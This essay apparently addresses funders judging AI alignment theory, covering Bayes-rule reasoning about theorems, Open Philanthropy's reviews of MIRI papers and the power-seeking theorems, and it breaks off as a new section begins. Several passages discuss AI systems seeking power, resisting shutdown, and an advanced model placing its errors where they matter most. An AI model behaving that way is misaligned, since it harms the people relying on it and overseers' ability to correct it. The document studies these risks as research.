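# Theorems as Evidence of Progress in AI Alignment Theory

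## What a theorem can and cannot tell a funder

AI alignment is the technical problem of designing, training and testing highly capable AI systems so that they do what their builders intend. Much of the research is experimental, which means people train a model, probe it and measure what it does. Alignment theory is the branch that works with definitions and proofs. Its researchers build a mathematical model of an AI system, or of the process that trains or supervises one, and try to prove what such a system must do, cannot do, or will do given enough data and computing time. *Theory*, an online map of the field, lists nine such research agendas with four to ten papers under each, from formal accounts of agency to predictions about whether advanced systems will seek power.

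Funders now put substantial money into such work. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, gave $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that long specialised in highly theoretical work. Ten years later the same funder, renamed Coefficient Giving, granted up to $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit that pursues both theory and experiment; $52 million of it depends on hiring and computing needs. Researchers from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the theory start-up Timaeus launched Resolution under its earlier name, Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). Resolution has since set up a team to continue MIRI's old line of research (Gillen, *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*). In Britain, UK AISI's Alignment Project has £27 million for alignment research and chose its first 60 projects from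 more than 800 applications. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists 15 further projects with budgets of up to £500,000 each.

Alignment theorists often cannot test their ideas by experiment because the systems that worry them most do not exist yet. Experiments on today's models help only to the extent that future models resemble them, and the alignment team at UK AISI thinks that such evidence alone may be too weak. In a guide for applicants, Open Philanthropy (2025) preferred thorough experiments to mathematics wherever experiments can answer the question, but made an exception for questions that would require a search through every possible input or output. Nobody can test a language model on every possible prompt, so a model that misbehaves on one prompt in a trillion will pass any feasible test. A proof can cover every prompt if its assumptions hold.

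A grantmaker who has paid for two years of this work therefore has little to inspect except papers, and the most firmly established results in those papers are theorems.

### What a theorem asserts

A few terms recur in these results. An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation. A reward function scores states or actions, and developers use it to define or train a policy. For example, a warehouse robot might earn a point for each parcel it delivers. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for its value, and an idealised agent acts to maximise expected utility, which is the sum of these values weighted by their probabilities. A 90% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 10% chance of one worth 0 give an expected utility of 9. Reward and utility are easy to confuse, but developers write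 reward functions to train real systems, while a utility function is part of a mathematical model of an agent. A trained network need not contain a utility function or behave as if it had one.

A theorem is a proven statement that if assumptions A, B and C hold, then D follows. If a critic shows that a real system violates C, the theorem is still true, but we can't tell from the proof whether D holds for that system. Theorems in alignment theory usually rest on some idealised assumptions, which no real system meets exactly. Unlimited computing time and perfect optimisation are common examples.

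UK AISI wants more asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process will produce a system with some stated property, such as honesty, once it has enough good human data, training time and network capacity. The proof doesn't establish when that will be. Results of this kind from learning theory usually promise a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is a small error rate. If ε is one in a thousand and the system answers a million questions, about a thousand answers will be wrong. How much harm they do depends on which answers they are. Standard learning theory treats the errors as randomly scattered, in which case most will probably be harmless. But UK AISI points out that a sufficiently advanced model might control where its failures fall. It could then give all thousand wrong answers on the questions that matter most, and the theorem would still hold.

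An impossibility result is a theorem that no system can have all the properties on a given list at once. An engineer can avoid this limit by giving up one of the properties or by building a system that does not meet the theorem's assumptions.

### Three questions to keep apart

A funder needs to know whether a theorem's proof holds, whether the result is new and hard, and whether it bears on real systems. A careful reader or a computer program can check the proof by logic alone. Mathematicians who know the neighbouring literature can judge novelty and difficulty. Whether the result bears on real systems depends on a relevance argument, the reasoning that connects the mathematical model to AI systems that exist or that somebody will build. That reasoning is usually informal, and checking the proof does not test it.

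Meteorologists have successfully applied chaos theory, whose theorems concern abstract dynamical systems, to the weather. *How theory can help AI safety*, an essay by researchers in agent foundations, explains that they can combine those theorems with observations of what kind of system the weather is, and then calculate how fast forecast errors grow. The result is a strong reason not to attempt a detailed forecast a month ahead. The mathematics alone would not have justified that advice, since someone had to check that the atmosphere was the right kind of system. Alignment theorists who write about machines that do not exist yet cannot make the equivalent check directly.

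Whether a theorem is correct, how hard it is to prove and whether it is relevant to real AI systems are separate questions. A correct and difficult theorem may describe agents that nobody will ever build, while one that a good student could prove in an afternoon may expose a flaw in a training method already in use. Funders have tended to ask about relevance separately, and lately to demand more of it. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had its advisers assess MIRI's research topics for relevance to AI risk and, separately, for the pace of progress. Its 2025 guide made "real-world validity" a condition of eligibility for theoretical work on how neural networks learn. Applicants should avoid relying heavily on assumptions that fail in realistic scenarios, and should verify that real networks do not commonly violate their claims. This condition is demanding, but it does not require every assumption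 to be exactly true, which would exclude nearly all theory. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* invites proofs of guarantees, impossibility results and error bounds for methods of supervising AI. It describes one assumption behind existing theorems as unrealistic for debates in ordinary language, and asks applicants to find something better.

### Four arguments for usefulness

Whether a theorem counts as progress also depends on how the work is supposed to help. The fullest published treatment of this question concerns MIRI's "highly reliable agent designs", which sought a complete, principled account of how an AI system should reason and decide. This work was part of agent foundations, research that seeks mathematical descriptions of reasoning, decision-making and goals in idealised agents. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022)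 found four arguments for how the work could help, which people had often confused with one another.

The most modest argument is incidental utility, which holds that the research improves understanding of some topics that matter for safety, without claiming that other research matters less. The researcher Wei Dai has defended decision theory as a way to understand failures that flawed decision procedures could cause in an AI. On this view, almost any sound theorem that reveals a possible failure counts as progress. The argument can justify giving this work a modest place in a portfolio, but not preferring it to other work. It can also fail if the research helps people build more powerful AI faster than it helps them make AI safe. Dai gave this worry as a reason for stopping his own work on decision theory.

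A larger claim is that theory can bring what MIRI calls deconfusion. People were once confused about infinity and electromagnetism, and then worked out how to reason about them. Proponents expect the same to happen with agency and reasoning, and think that without it safety is close to hopeless, as a Moon landing would have been without calculus. The final product need not be an exact theory. A theorem counts as progress here if it turns a vague worry into a precise problem, or proves that two properties everyone had assumed compatible are not. One candidate is the Löbian obstacle, a difficulty about whether an agent that relies on proofs can trust its successor. The length and difficulty of the proof hardly matter. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, whom Rice and Manheim quote, expected the usable ideas to have very simple cores and the complicated parts never to reach real AIs. The safety researcher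 Rohin Shah objects that there are too many steps between loosely improved understanding and a safe machine. Others argue that work on present-day machine learning clears up confusion too.

The other two arguments require an exact theory, but they differ in how many systems it has to cover. The precise specification argument requires a theory that lets us understand and predict, to our satisfaction, how at least one advanced AI system will act. Engineers would then build that system from the ground up. The prediction argument requires a theory that does this for every advanced system, including those that companies train by methods nobody understands well. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made the prediction argument, though critics seem to have attributed it to MIRI. The researcher John Wentworth is working towards such a theory, which he compares to statistical mechanics,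 because statistical mechanics lets physicists predict the behaviour of matter that they could never calculate particle by particle.

Which theorems count as progress depends on whether the goal is precise specification or prediction. For specification, progress means proving that a particular design has the desired property, ideally with a bound on the computing power it needs and some way to combine it with other parts. The design may look nothing like current AI. That proof is worth very little for prediction, which requires theorems that apply to a broad class of systems, including trained networks. If a single real system meets the assumptions only loosely and behaves differently, that is a serious problem for a predictive theory but not for a specification. The power-seeking theorems, which concern what optimal policies tend to do across many reward functions, belong with prediction.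 Results on corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to accept correction or shutdown without resisting, manipulating or evading it, can serve either purpose.

Critics of both arguments either doubt that an exact theory exists, since good reasoning may be inherently messy, or doubt that it would help. Rice and Manheim attribute the second doubt to Daniel Dewey, who was a program officer at Open Philanthropy. His examples were AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent, and Solomonoff induction, a description of an ideal predictor. Both are exact, but neither seemed to him to have been useful in real AI systems. *How theory can help AI safety* is more modest than either argument and expects agent foundations to yield mostly qualitative results. These would be like knowing that an algorithm's running time grows with the cube of its input size, which steers programmers away from it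 without their having to calculate the time in seconds. This seems the most plausible of these ambitions, but it still requires the model to resemble the real system in the respect that matters.

As Rice and Manheim set it out, the case for making this research the top priority depends on three conditions: AI safety matters, safety work on machine learning is unlikely to succeed, and one of the three stronger arguments holds. The argument from precise specification holds only if someone can find an exact theory and someone can use it. A new theorem mostly supports the claim that someone can find such a theory.

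### How far a theorem should move a funder

Evidence, in the sense that matters here, is whatever one would expect to see more often if a claim were true than if it were false. The odds form of Bayes' rule says by how much to change one's mind:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

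In an example with invented numbers, a funder gives a research agenda a 20% chance of being productive, meaning that further work on it would yield results other researchers or developers could use. The team then publishes a correct theorem. The funder judges that a productive agenda would have yielded such a theorem 60% of the time, and an unproductive one 40%. Multiplying the prior odds (0.20/0.80 = 0.25) by the likelihood ratio (0.60/0.40 = 1.5) gives posterior odds of 0.375, or a probability of about 27%. If no theorem had appeared, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.40/0.60, and the probability would have fallen to about 14%.

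The theorem raises the credence by only seven percentage points because an unproductive agenda would have had a 40% chance of yielding it too. Able mathematicians choose their own problems, and when a proof fails they can add an assumption or weaken the conclusion until it goes through, so an agenda that leads nowhere can still produce a steady supply of theorems. If that chance were only 5%, the ratio would be 12 and the credence would rise to 75%, so this is the number to debate. A funder also cannot multiply the odds by 1.5 again for each further theorem unless the theorems are independent given whether the agenda is productive, and papers by the same people about the same model rarely are.

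The likelihood ratio also depends on the claim being tested. Suppose the funder wants to know whether the research team is strong, starts at even odds, and thinks that a strong team would prove a theorem this hard 60% of the time and a weak one 10%. The ratio is then 6, and the funder's credence that the team is strong rises from 50% to about 86%. Open Philanthropy used theorems this way when it reviewed MIRI's papers, asking for a selection that favoured newer staff so that it could judge whether an additional hire would contribute. Knowing that a team is skilled is useful because skilled people can move to a better problem, but even a brilliant team can spend years on an intractable agenda.

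A theorem is less direct evidence about safety than about whether an agenda is productive. Suppose that a productive agenda has a one in ten chance of making an advanced AI system appreciably safer, an unproductive one has none, and the theorem has no bearing on that one in ten. Then the result that raised the probability that the agenda is productive from 20% to 27% raises the probability of a safety benefit from 2% to 2.7%. A theorem can even count in favor of an agenda while lowering the chance of safety. For example, a proof that no system can combine two properties that a safety plan depends on would be a success for the agenda that produced it and bad news about the plan. Resolution has said that it will spend part of its grant on finding obstacles that show why alignment is hard, and a funder who counted only good news about safety would score that work as a failure.

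## Checking the proof and judging how hard and surprising it is

A funder can check a theorem in four steps: write out its exact assumptions and conclusion, compare them with the wording of the abstract and the publicity, check the proof, and find out what mathematicians already knew. The first two steps take little effort, because a careful reader can do them without being able to follow the proof. They should come first, since a theorem that proves very little may not be worth a week of a specialist's time.

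MIRI's work on logical uncertainty is a good case to practise on, because outside experts reviewed it for Open Philanthropy and their comments and MIRI's replies are public. A reasoner is logically uncertain about a fact when it has enough information to work the fact out but has not done the calculation, as most people are about the thousandth digit of π. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) asked in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* how a program could learn from the results of smaller computations to predict the results of those too large to run.

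### What the theorem assumes and promises

The paper treats the problem as a forecasting game. At each step a learner predicts an outcome, such as whether a certain program will output 1, and incurs a loss that depends on how far off the prediction was. The learner sees the true outcome later, if at all, and the delays can grow without limit. It can consult a possibly infinite list of forecasters, any of which may decline to predict on some steps.

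The usual method of trusting whichever forecasters have the lowest total loss so far fails when feedback is delayed for a long time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one toss of a fair coin decides the outcomes of the first 10 steps, a second toss decides the next 100 and a third the next 1,000. The learner sees the outcomes of each batch only after the batch ends. The best forecast is always 50%, and the loss at each step is the square of the error. If the tosses come up tails, tails and heads, a forecaster that always gives heads a 100% chance has a total loss of 110, while one that always gives 50% has a total loss of 277.5. The worse forecaster has a large lead because of a single toss, and a learner that trusts it will confidently predict heads for the next 10,000 steps.

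The paper's algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on steps spaced far enough apart that each outcome arrives before the next prediction is due. In the coin example, this leaves one step per batch, where the bad forecaster loses 2 points and the good one loses 0.75. EvOp scores each forecaster by its worst comparison with any rival, adds a handicap that grows down the list of forecasters, and copies the forecaster with the lowest total.

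The main result is Theorem 5 in the reviewers' numbering and Theorem 1 in the current version. It states that, with probability 1,

|loss of EvOp − loss of *f*| → 0

on the steps where *f* makes predictions, for every forecaster *f* on the list that meets the theorem's conditions. Written out, the assumptions are:

- A probability distribution generates the outcomes and their delays.
- *f* is Bayes-optimal, which means that no other prediction would have a lower expected loss given everything observed so far.
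- *f* makes infinitely many predictions, and the outcome of every one of them eventually arrives.
- The loss is strongly convex (it curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere, so two clearly different predictions cannot both be optimal), and a small change in a prediction never causes a huge change in the loss.

The order of the quantifiers ("for every" and "there is") also matters. The result is strong in that a single algorithm works for every suitable *f*, but its guarantee about time is weaker. For any chosen gap, there is a step after which the actual gap stays smaller, and that step depends on the environment, the list of forecasters and luck. The guarantee is asymptotic, and the theorem gives no way to work out when it takes hold. The theorem also guarantees nothing if the best forecaster on the list is excellent but slightly short of optimal.

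A second theorem bounds the wait, under the extra assumptions that the list is finite and that all forecasters always predict and keep disagreeing. The bound comes from repeatedly applying a function that combines the longest delays with the longest waits between disagreements. If that function were 2ⁿ, an invented but not extreme example, then starting from 1 it would give 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and next a number with nearly 20,000 digits. Some real programs never halt, so for them the delay is infinite and there is no bound. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that to call these bounds weak "is an understatement". The paper also contains a small slip, since the text introducing the theorem gives the probability of convergence as *p*, while the theorem itself gives it as at least 1 − *p*.

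### Comparing the theorem with its publicity

The abstract describes speed frankly and says that the paper works mainly with randomly generated outcomes, but it does not mention that an optimal forecaster must already be on the list. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) announced the result together with a companion paper, *Inductive Coherence*, and said that MIRI could now solve each of the two subproblems "in isolation". MIRI's website also claimed that, "in a specific technical sense", the algorithm ends up with correct probabilities on any predictable subsequence.

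In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the first external reviewer doubted that this was a correct reading of Theorem 5, for reasons unrelated to the proof. The reviewer asked why delays should matter if the learner faces a single type of computation, since every relevant outcome eventually arrives and an ordinary algorithm would collect enough samples. If the learner faces several types, the reviewer thought it should receive some information about which type comes next, but in the paper it has only the order of events.

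In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) replied that the learner is meant to deal with all computations together. One imagines running every program in turn and telling the learner each program's number, halting time and output as the result comes in. The learner has to find the later programs that it can predict. Soares conceded that this is very difficult and that the paper therefore makes very strong assumptions. On the delays, he pointed to an environment in the paper that works like the coin example, where standard methods fail even though every outcome arrives. That seems a fair answer to the first half of the reviewer's dilemma.

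The website's sentence about predictable subsequences is therefore defensible if "predictable" means that some forecaster on the list already predicts them optimally, though few readers would guess that. The claim to have solved the subproblem is harder to defend, and the strongest evidence against it is in the paper itself. Real computations are deterministic, so a theorem about random outcomes does not directly apply to them. Garrabrant and colleagues expected it to extend to sequences that look random to every forecaster on the list, but they had no satisfactory definition of "looks random" for forecasters with limited computing time. A definition exists for forecasters without such limits, but it does not help here because it covers sequences such as the digits of Chaitin's Ω (the probability that a randomly chosen program halts), on which no program can do better than to say 50% every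 time. The paper adds that even a suitable definition would not mean that EvOp predicts large computations well.

The same reviewer found it "rather intriguing if not self-defeating" to allow infinitely many experts and unlimited computing power when the original question arises from a shortage of computing power. Soares answered a similar complaint about *Inductive Coherence* by saying that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. Earlier descriptions of ideal prediction could not run on any computer, so in his view even an algorithm too slow to use was progress. Whether such progress is enough depends on what the funder is paying for, but Soares's claim is more modest than the website's.

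### The gap in Lemma 7

The proof of the main theorem rests on two lemmas. By Lemma 7 (Lemma 1 in the current version), the optimal forecaster's score almost surely stays below some limit. By the next lemma, the score of any forecaster that keeps disagreeing noticeably with the optimal one grows without limit. Low scores are better, and the handicap rules out all but finitely many forecasters, so EvOp ends up choosing only among forecasters that converge to the optimal predictions.

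The proof of Lemma 7 treats each comparison between the optimal forecaster and a rival as a bet. The rival can win by luck, but on average gains nothing. A standard type of inequality then shows that a long run of luck is exponentially unlikely, provided each bet is fair given everything known when it starts.

The first external reviewer found that the proof did not establish this condition. The variables representing "everything known" were defined in terms of the total number of comparisons, which depends on later events. This matters because information about later events can change the odds. If a gambler stops after his first win, anyone who learns that he kept playing after a certain toss also learns that he lost it, and given that knowledge the toss was not a fair bet.

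A second problem was that the authors had used a random threshold in the inequality, which limits the probability that the rival's gains exceed a fixed amount. The reviewer showed that this fails when the threshold is set equal to whatever the gains turn out to be, because the gains then reach it with certainty, while the inequality would give a probability below 1. The authors had also asserted without proof that their variables form a Markov chain, in which the past affects the future only through the present state. The reviewer concluded that "the validity of the results cannot be established", but suspected that considerable effort could fix the proof.

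Before the reviews, Soares had written that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called the result incorrect. Afterwards he agreed that the proof was "a bit lax". His co-author Jessica Taylor uploaded clarifications, which the authors added to the paper. The repair looks sound on the points the reviewer raised. Whether a step belongs to the comparison can be determined from the observations before it. Each variable records everything observed up to its time, which makes the Markov property easy to see. For the threshold, the current version fixes the number of comparisons, bounds the probability for that number, and adds up the bounds for all possible numbers, as the reviewer suggested.

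One later step in the current proof still goes the wrong way, however. The sum of the bounds contains the factor

1 / (1 − e^(−c/m²))

where c is a positive constant and m is a whole number that sets how large a disagreement must be to count. The paper replaces m with 1, on the grounds that m is at least 1. But the factor grows with m, so this gives its smallest value when the proof needs an upper bound. With c = 1, for example, the factor is about 1.6 for m = 1 and 4.5 for m = 2. Luckily the lemma survives. For large m the factor grows only about as fast as m², and the next line multiplies it by a term that shrinks exponentially in m, so the total still goes to zero.

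A funder who hears that a proof has a gap should ask whether the theorem is false, unproved or badly written up. In 2016 the reviewer judged it unproved, but later clarifications suggest it was badly written up. If the theorem had been false, there would have been no result, whereas a bad write-up is mainly evidence about how carefully the team works. The clarifications came from one of the paper's own authors, so a funder with a lot of money at stake would also have wanted the reviewer to read them.

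### What mathematicians already knew

Experts can disagree about what is already in the literature. The second external reviewer for Open Philanthropy believed that the paper under review was the only one to consider unbounded delays. The first supplied a long list of related work, including a 2013 paper by Joulani, György and Szepesvári. Regret is the difference between a learner's total loss and that of the best forecaster in hindsight, and the 2013 paper shows that average regret can shrink to zero under unbounded delays as long as the delays grow more slowly than time. The first reviewer said that the MIRI researchers had wrongly described this paper as needing bounded delays and had missed a relevant 2015 paper by Quanrud and Khashabi.

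The reviewer who gave references is easier to believe. But that reviewer also thought the exact results were new, even though they considered the negative one, that no algorithm can always keep up with the best forecaster, trivial. Novelty in this sense is easy to achieve, since there is nearly always a combination of assumptions nobody has tried. It is more useful to ask each reviewer to name the closest earlier result and say what the new one adds.

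The first reviewer did something like this by asking why the authors had not used the simplest known algorithm, which gives each forecaster a weight that falls exponentially with its past loss. Soares replied that this algorithm fails in an environment like the coin example. A long batch of heads makes it wrongly assign near-certainty to heads, and letting old evidence fade does not fix the problem. Anyone can check this answer, and it explains the new method's contribution better than the abstract does.

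Another doubt was about the abstract's claim that optimal forecasters might not have average regret that goes to zero, which the second reviewer thought was wrong under the standard definition. In the coin example, both are right, because they average over the tosses and pick the best forecaster in different orders. If we first average over all possible tosses and then pick the best forecaster, the one that says 50% wins and has no regret. If we first toss the coins and then pick the winner in hindsight, the 50% forecaster's regret jumps after every long batch. A reader who has written out the definitions can spot such a difference without knowing the field.

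### What a proof assistant can certify

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, which many mathematicians now use, the author writes the definitions, the statement and the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every inference. If the kernel accepts the proof and has no relevant bug, the statement follows from the definitions and axioms.

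A proof assistant would have helped with Lemma 7. Formalising the bets would have required stating exactly what is known at each moment, and the kernel would have rejected the random threshold until someone repaired it. It would also have rejected the step that replaces m with 1, which a tired reader can easily accept.

A formal proof in Lean would not have helped with the other doubts. Lean accepts a theorem with a very strong assumption as readily as one with a mild assumption. If the assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them, so Lean will accept a theorem about objects that cannot exist. A proof may also depend on an extra axiom or on a placeholder for an unfinished step. Lean can list these, but somebody has to look at the list. No proof assistant can check whether the formal definition of "forecaster" or "optimal" captures what a safety researcher means, or whether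 a sentence on a website describes the theorem fairly. With a formal proof, a reviewer can skip the proof and spend the time on the definitions and the statement.

Alignment researchers have used proof assistants since at least 2015, when Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar published *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*. The paper's motivating example is software that installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is acceptable, with each new version doing the same for its successor. Fallenstein and Kumar built a copy of HOL, a formal logic with its own proof assistants, inside HOL itself. They also built a prototype that automatically proves theorems of roughly this form: if the inner copy can prove a formula by assuming that *n* extremely large sets exist, then the formula is true outside, provided that *n* + 1 such sets exist. Each additional level of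 self-checking therefore requires one more of these sets.

Open Philanthropy's external reviewer of that paper knew of no earlier system that could support a tower of such reasoning of any chosen height in a general-purpose logic, but warned that non-experts might easily overlook what was missing. Apparently nobody had yet built a proof checker that runs inside the inner copy, which self-updating software would need, or tried the method on a single self-updating program. Two of Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that practical AI systems would run into this problem. Soares instead valued formalisation as a test, because putting an idea into code reveals difficulties that go unnoticed in an informal argument. The follow-on project had already run into many practical problems.

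### Difficulty as a signal

Academics use hard proofs as evidence of ability because weak researchers can rarely produce them. Open Philanthropy asked its reviewers how hard it would be for someone else to derive similar results. For the unbounded-delays paper, the first external reviewer thought a junior professor or postdoc with the right background could replicate the results in a couple of weeks, and would need a month or two for a correct write-up. The second thought any competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. These estimates differ by a factor of about ten, but both are low. Soares agreed that the algorithm was "pretty easy to come up with".

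The external reviewer of the work on HOL gave a very different estimate, guessing that about 20 people in the world could begin such a project immediately. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research because it addressed a problem that future AI systems probably would not have. The work's difficulty was good evidence of Fallenstein and Kumar's ability, but it didn't show whether the problem mattered.

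Eliezer Yudkowsky went further and treated difficulty as a warning. In an email written before the reviews and reprinted by Soares, he argued that academics compete to look impressive and so drift towards problems that let them produce difficult proofs. When MIRI's own solution to a problem looked hard, he thought its researchers were still confused and were grasping at complicated results to improve their understanding a little. He expected any usable idea to have a simple core that would fit into three paragraphs and make a reviewer who had not spent five years on the problem think, "Oh I could have thought of that."

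His example was causal models, where the central concept is simple and Judea Pearl's proofs about it are complicated. This is a reasonable account of how many good ideas look, and he did not invent it to excuse a bad review. But trivial results also seem easy. If a funder accepts that valuable work will seem easy, a reviewer who says "a student could do this in a day" has given no evidence against it, and the funder needs another way to tell valuable simple ideas from trivial ones. The best way is to look at the history of the problem. If capable people had worked on it and missed the idea, or had been making a mistake that the idea corrects, its simplicity is no objection. There is little sign of either for the unbounded-delays paper. Soares himself thought the paper was not particularly compelling on its own, and valued it mainly for what came from combining it with *Inductive Coherence*.

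The two views are less opposed than they seem, because a hard proof is evidence of the team's ability and a simple idea that others had missed is evidence that the agenda is productive. A funder should not expect one theorem to be strong evidence of both.

### Theorem-proving and theory-building

The same disagreement came up in public after Open Philanthropy announced its 2016 grant to MIRI. In *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, Cotton-Barratt (2016) thought Open Philanthropy's assessment of MIRI's progress was unfair. In the comments, he guessed that the reviewers had tried to measure how technically impressive the theorems were. He agreed that this is often a decent proxy for the researchers' ability, but he cared about "their theory-building rather than their theorem-proving". By theory-building he meant finding the right definitions and framing a vague problem so that people can work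 on it.

Jacob Steinhardt, a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and one of the reviewers, replied that he and at least some of the others cared a great deal about theory-building. He quoted the first external reviewer's doubts about what Theorem 5 means as evidence. Those doubts are about whether the model fits the question, so they would remain even if the proof were perfect and very hard. Cotton-Barratt accepted that he had mischaracterised the reviews.

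They still differed on how to judge a definition. Steinhardt thought that a definition should be judged by how relevant it is to the original problem and how rich a theory it supports, and that nobody can assess it apart from that theory. He cited a paper of his own on machine learning and security, whose definitions had led to unexpectedly strong results. Cotton-Barratt was not sure about richness. He wrote that the right definition sometimes makes the answer to an important question extremely clear without any sophisticated mathematics. He attributed the disagreement to how each side treated unclear writing. If MIRI could not explain the value of its work, Open Philanthropy suspected that the work might not have much value, whereas he was inclined to give MIRI the benefit of the doubt.

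Steinhardt's standard is easier to apply, since a funder can count and inspect the results a definition has led to, but it may miss a definition whose only value is making a hard question easy. Cotton-Barratt's standard also allows a test, because if a definition makes the answer to an important question clear, its authors should be able to state both in a page. For the unbounded-delays paper, the answer would be that one can learn from badly delayed and correlated outcomes by comparing forecasters only on independent steps. This idea is clear and sensible, though small.

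### Surprise, and what a proof shows when proofs are cheap

Surprise, if defined carefully, is a better guide than difficulty to whether an agenda is productive. A theorem is surprising in this sense if it would have been unlikely to appear had the agenda been unproductive. It does not have to be likely if the agenda is productive. Suppose a productive agenda had a probability of 0.3 of yielding a certain theorem within the grant period, and an unproductive one 0.03. The likelihood ratio is 10, so by the odds formula a funder who began 20% confident that the agenda was productive moves to about 71%, even though the theorem would probably not have appeared in either case.

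These probabilities are hard to estimate once the theorem is known, because a proof one has just read tends to look obvious. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers left a record of this change in judgement. After reading only the abstract of the unbounded-delays paper, the adviser noted that it was not immediately obvious that the result should even be true, since for any way of spacing out the comparisons there might be worse delays. The adviser then thought of a trivial algorithm that waits for each outcome before considering the next, and hoped that this was not the whole paper, but later realised that the algorithm can get stuck because some outcomes never arrive. After reading everything, the adviser judged that novelty and difficulty were not very high, since it is well known that a learner whose list includes the true model can cope with an unrepresentative sample of outcomes. A funder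 who wants to measure surprise should collect judgements from before experts read the proof as well as after, by first showing them the statement and asking for a probability.

Machines that write proofs change these numbers. In July 2025 the best AI system solved about 5% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Problems with known answers are easier to score than new research, but OpenAI has since published new research too. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), it released 722 manuscripts from a model that is not yet public. Many come with Lean proofs. OpenAI warns that the results nobody has formalised could contain errors,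 according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

That warning applies to any theorem a grantee produces in the same way. At one manuscript a day, a specialist would need about three working years to check 722 of them, and flaws like those in Lemma 7 take longer than a day to find. Formal proofs remove most of this work, but someone still has to read each definition and statement.

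Suppose an automated prover is available to everybody, and the two probabilities in the earlier example rise to 0.4 and 0.2. The smaller probability has risen nearly sevenfold and the larger by only a third, so their ratio falls from 10 to 2. The same theorem now raises the funder's confidence from 20% to only about 33%. A team that can try a thousand statements overnight will find some that are true, so the funder should also ask how many the team tried and who chose the one in the report.

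A correct proof still establishes its theorem, however little effort it took. But it no longer shows that the team has rare technical skill, or that its subject is rich enough for able people to make headway, so more of the evidence has to come from the choice of definitions and questions. Garrabrant and colleagues ended their paper with three open problems. An automated prover could make a start on two of them, which are to make EvOp converge faster and to make a learner converge on the best available forecaster when none is optimal. The third is to define what it means for a sequence to look random to forecasters with limited computing time. A prover can work out what follows from a proposed definition, but people still have to decide whether it captures the notion they wanted.

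Funders can also ask for more when proofs take less work. The first external reviewer of the unbounded-delays paper asked why it needed infinitely many experts and a strongly convex loss. Answering each question could have taken weeks in 2016. A team with a good prover can now drop one assumption at a time and look for a proof or a counterexample, and a funder can reasonably expect the paper to include the results.

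## Comparing assumptions with real systems: the power-seeking theorems

A funder can test a relevance argument by listing, for each assumption in the theorem, what corresponds to it in a trained AI system and which parts of the conclusion still hold if the two don't match. Some assumptions matter little because a similar proof works without them, while others matter a great deal because the forecast people draw from the theorem depends on them.

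The power-seeking theorems suit this comparison because people mainly dispute their relevance, not their proofs. Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell have argued that highly intelligent machines would tend to seek power whatever their goals, because resources and continued operation help with almost any goal. Bostrom calls his version the instrumental convergence thesis. Sceptics, including Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador, suspected that such worries project human instincts onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) tried to clarify the dispute with mathematics. According to their abstract, "most reward functions make it optimal to seek power" in environments with certain symmetries.

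### Markov decision processes and power

The theorem concerns Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards. A Markov decision process has a finite list of states, a list of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. Here the reward function scores states, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards, so that a reward *t* steps away counts for γᵗ of its value. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its value. An optimal policy collects as much discounted reward as any policy could or, when γ = 1, as high an average reward over the long run.

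Suppose a robot is in a hallway. If it goes left, it switches off for good. If it goes right, it enters a passage, from which it can settle permanently in either the kitchen or the library.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

where V\* is the most discounted reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards, R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and the average runs over a range of reward functions. They subtract R(*s*) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front turns a total into an average per step, which stops the number from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

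If the reward of every state is a random number between 0 and 1, the "off" state has power 1/2, because the robot has to take whatever reward is there. The passage has power 2/3, because the robot can choose the better of two such rewards, which is 2/3 on average. One action is more power-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power. Power here means the ability to achieve a range of goals, so an agent can have power even if there is no one else in the model.

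An appendix to the 2021 paper shows that the final version of the link between good policies and this kind of power is not true by definition, though Turner once thought an early version a bit tautological. In a small environment with random rewards, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the first action is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) repeats the example.

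This can happen because power is an average over goals, which a few goals with a lot to gain can raise. Suppose one action is worth 10 for one of three goals and 4 for the other two, while a second action is worth 5 for all three. The first action has the higher average, 6 against 5, but the second is better for two of the three goals. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a further condition to connect power with optimal behaviour.

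### Counting permutations

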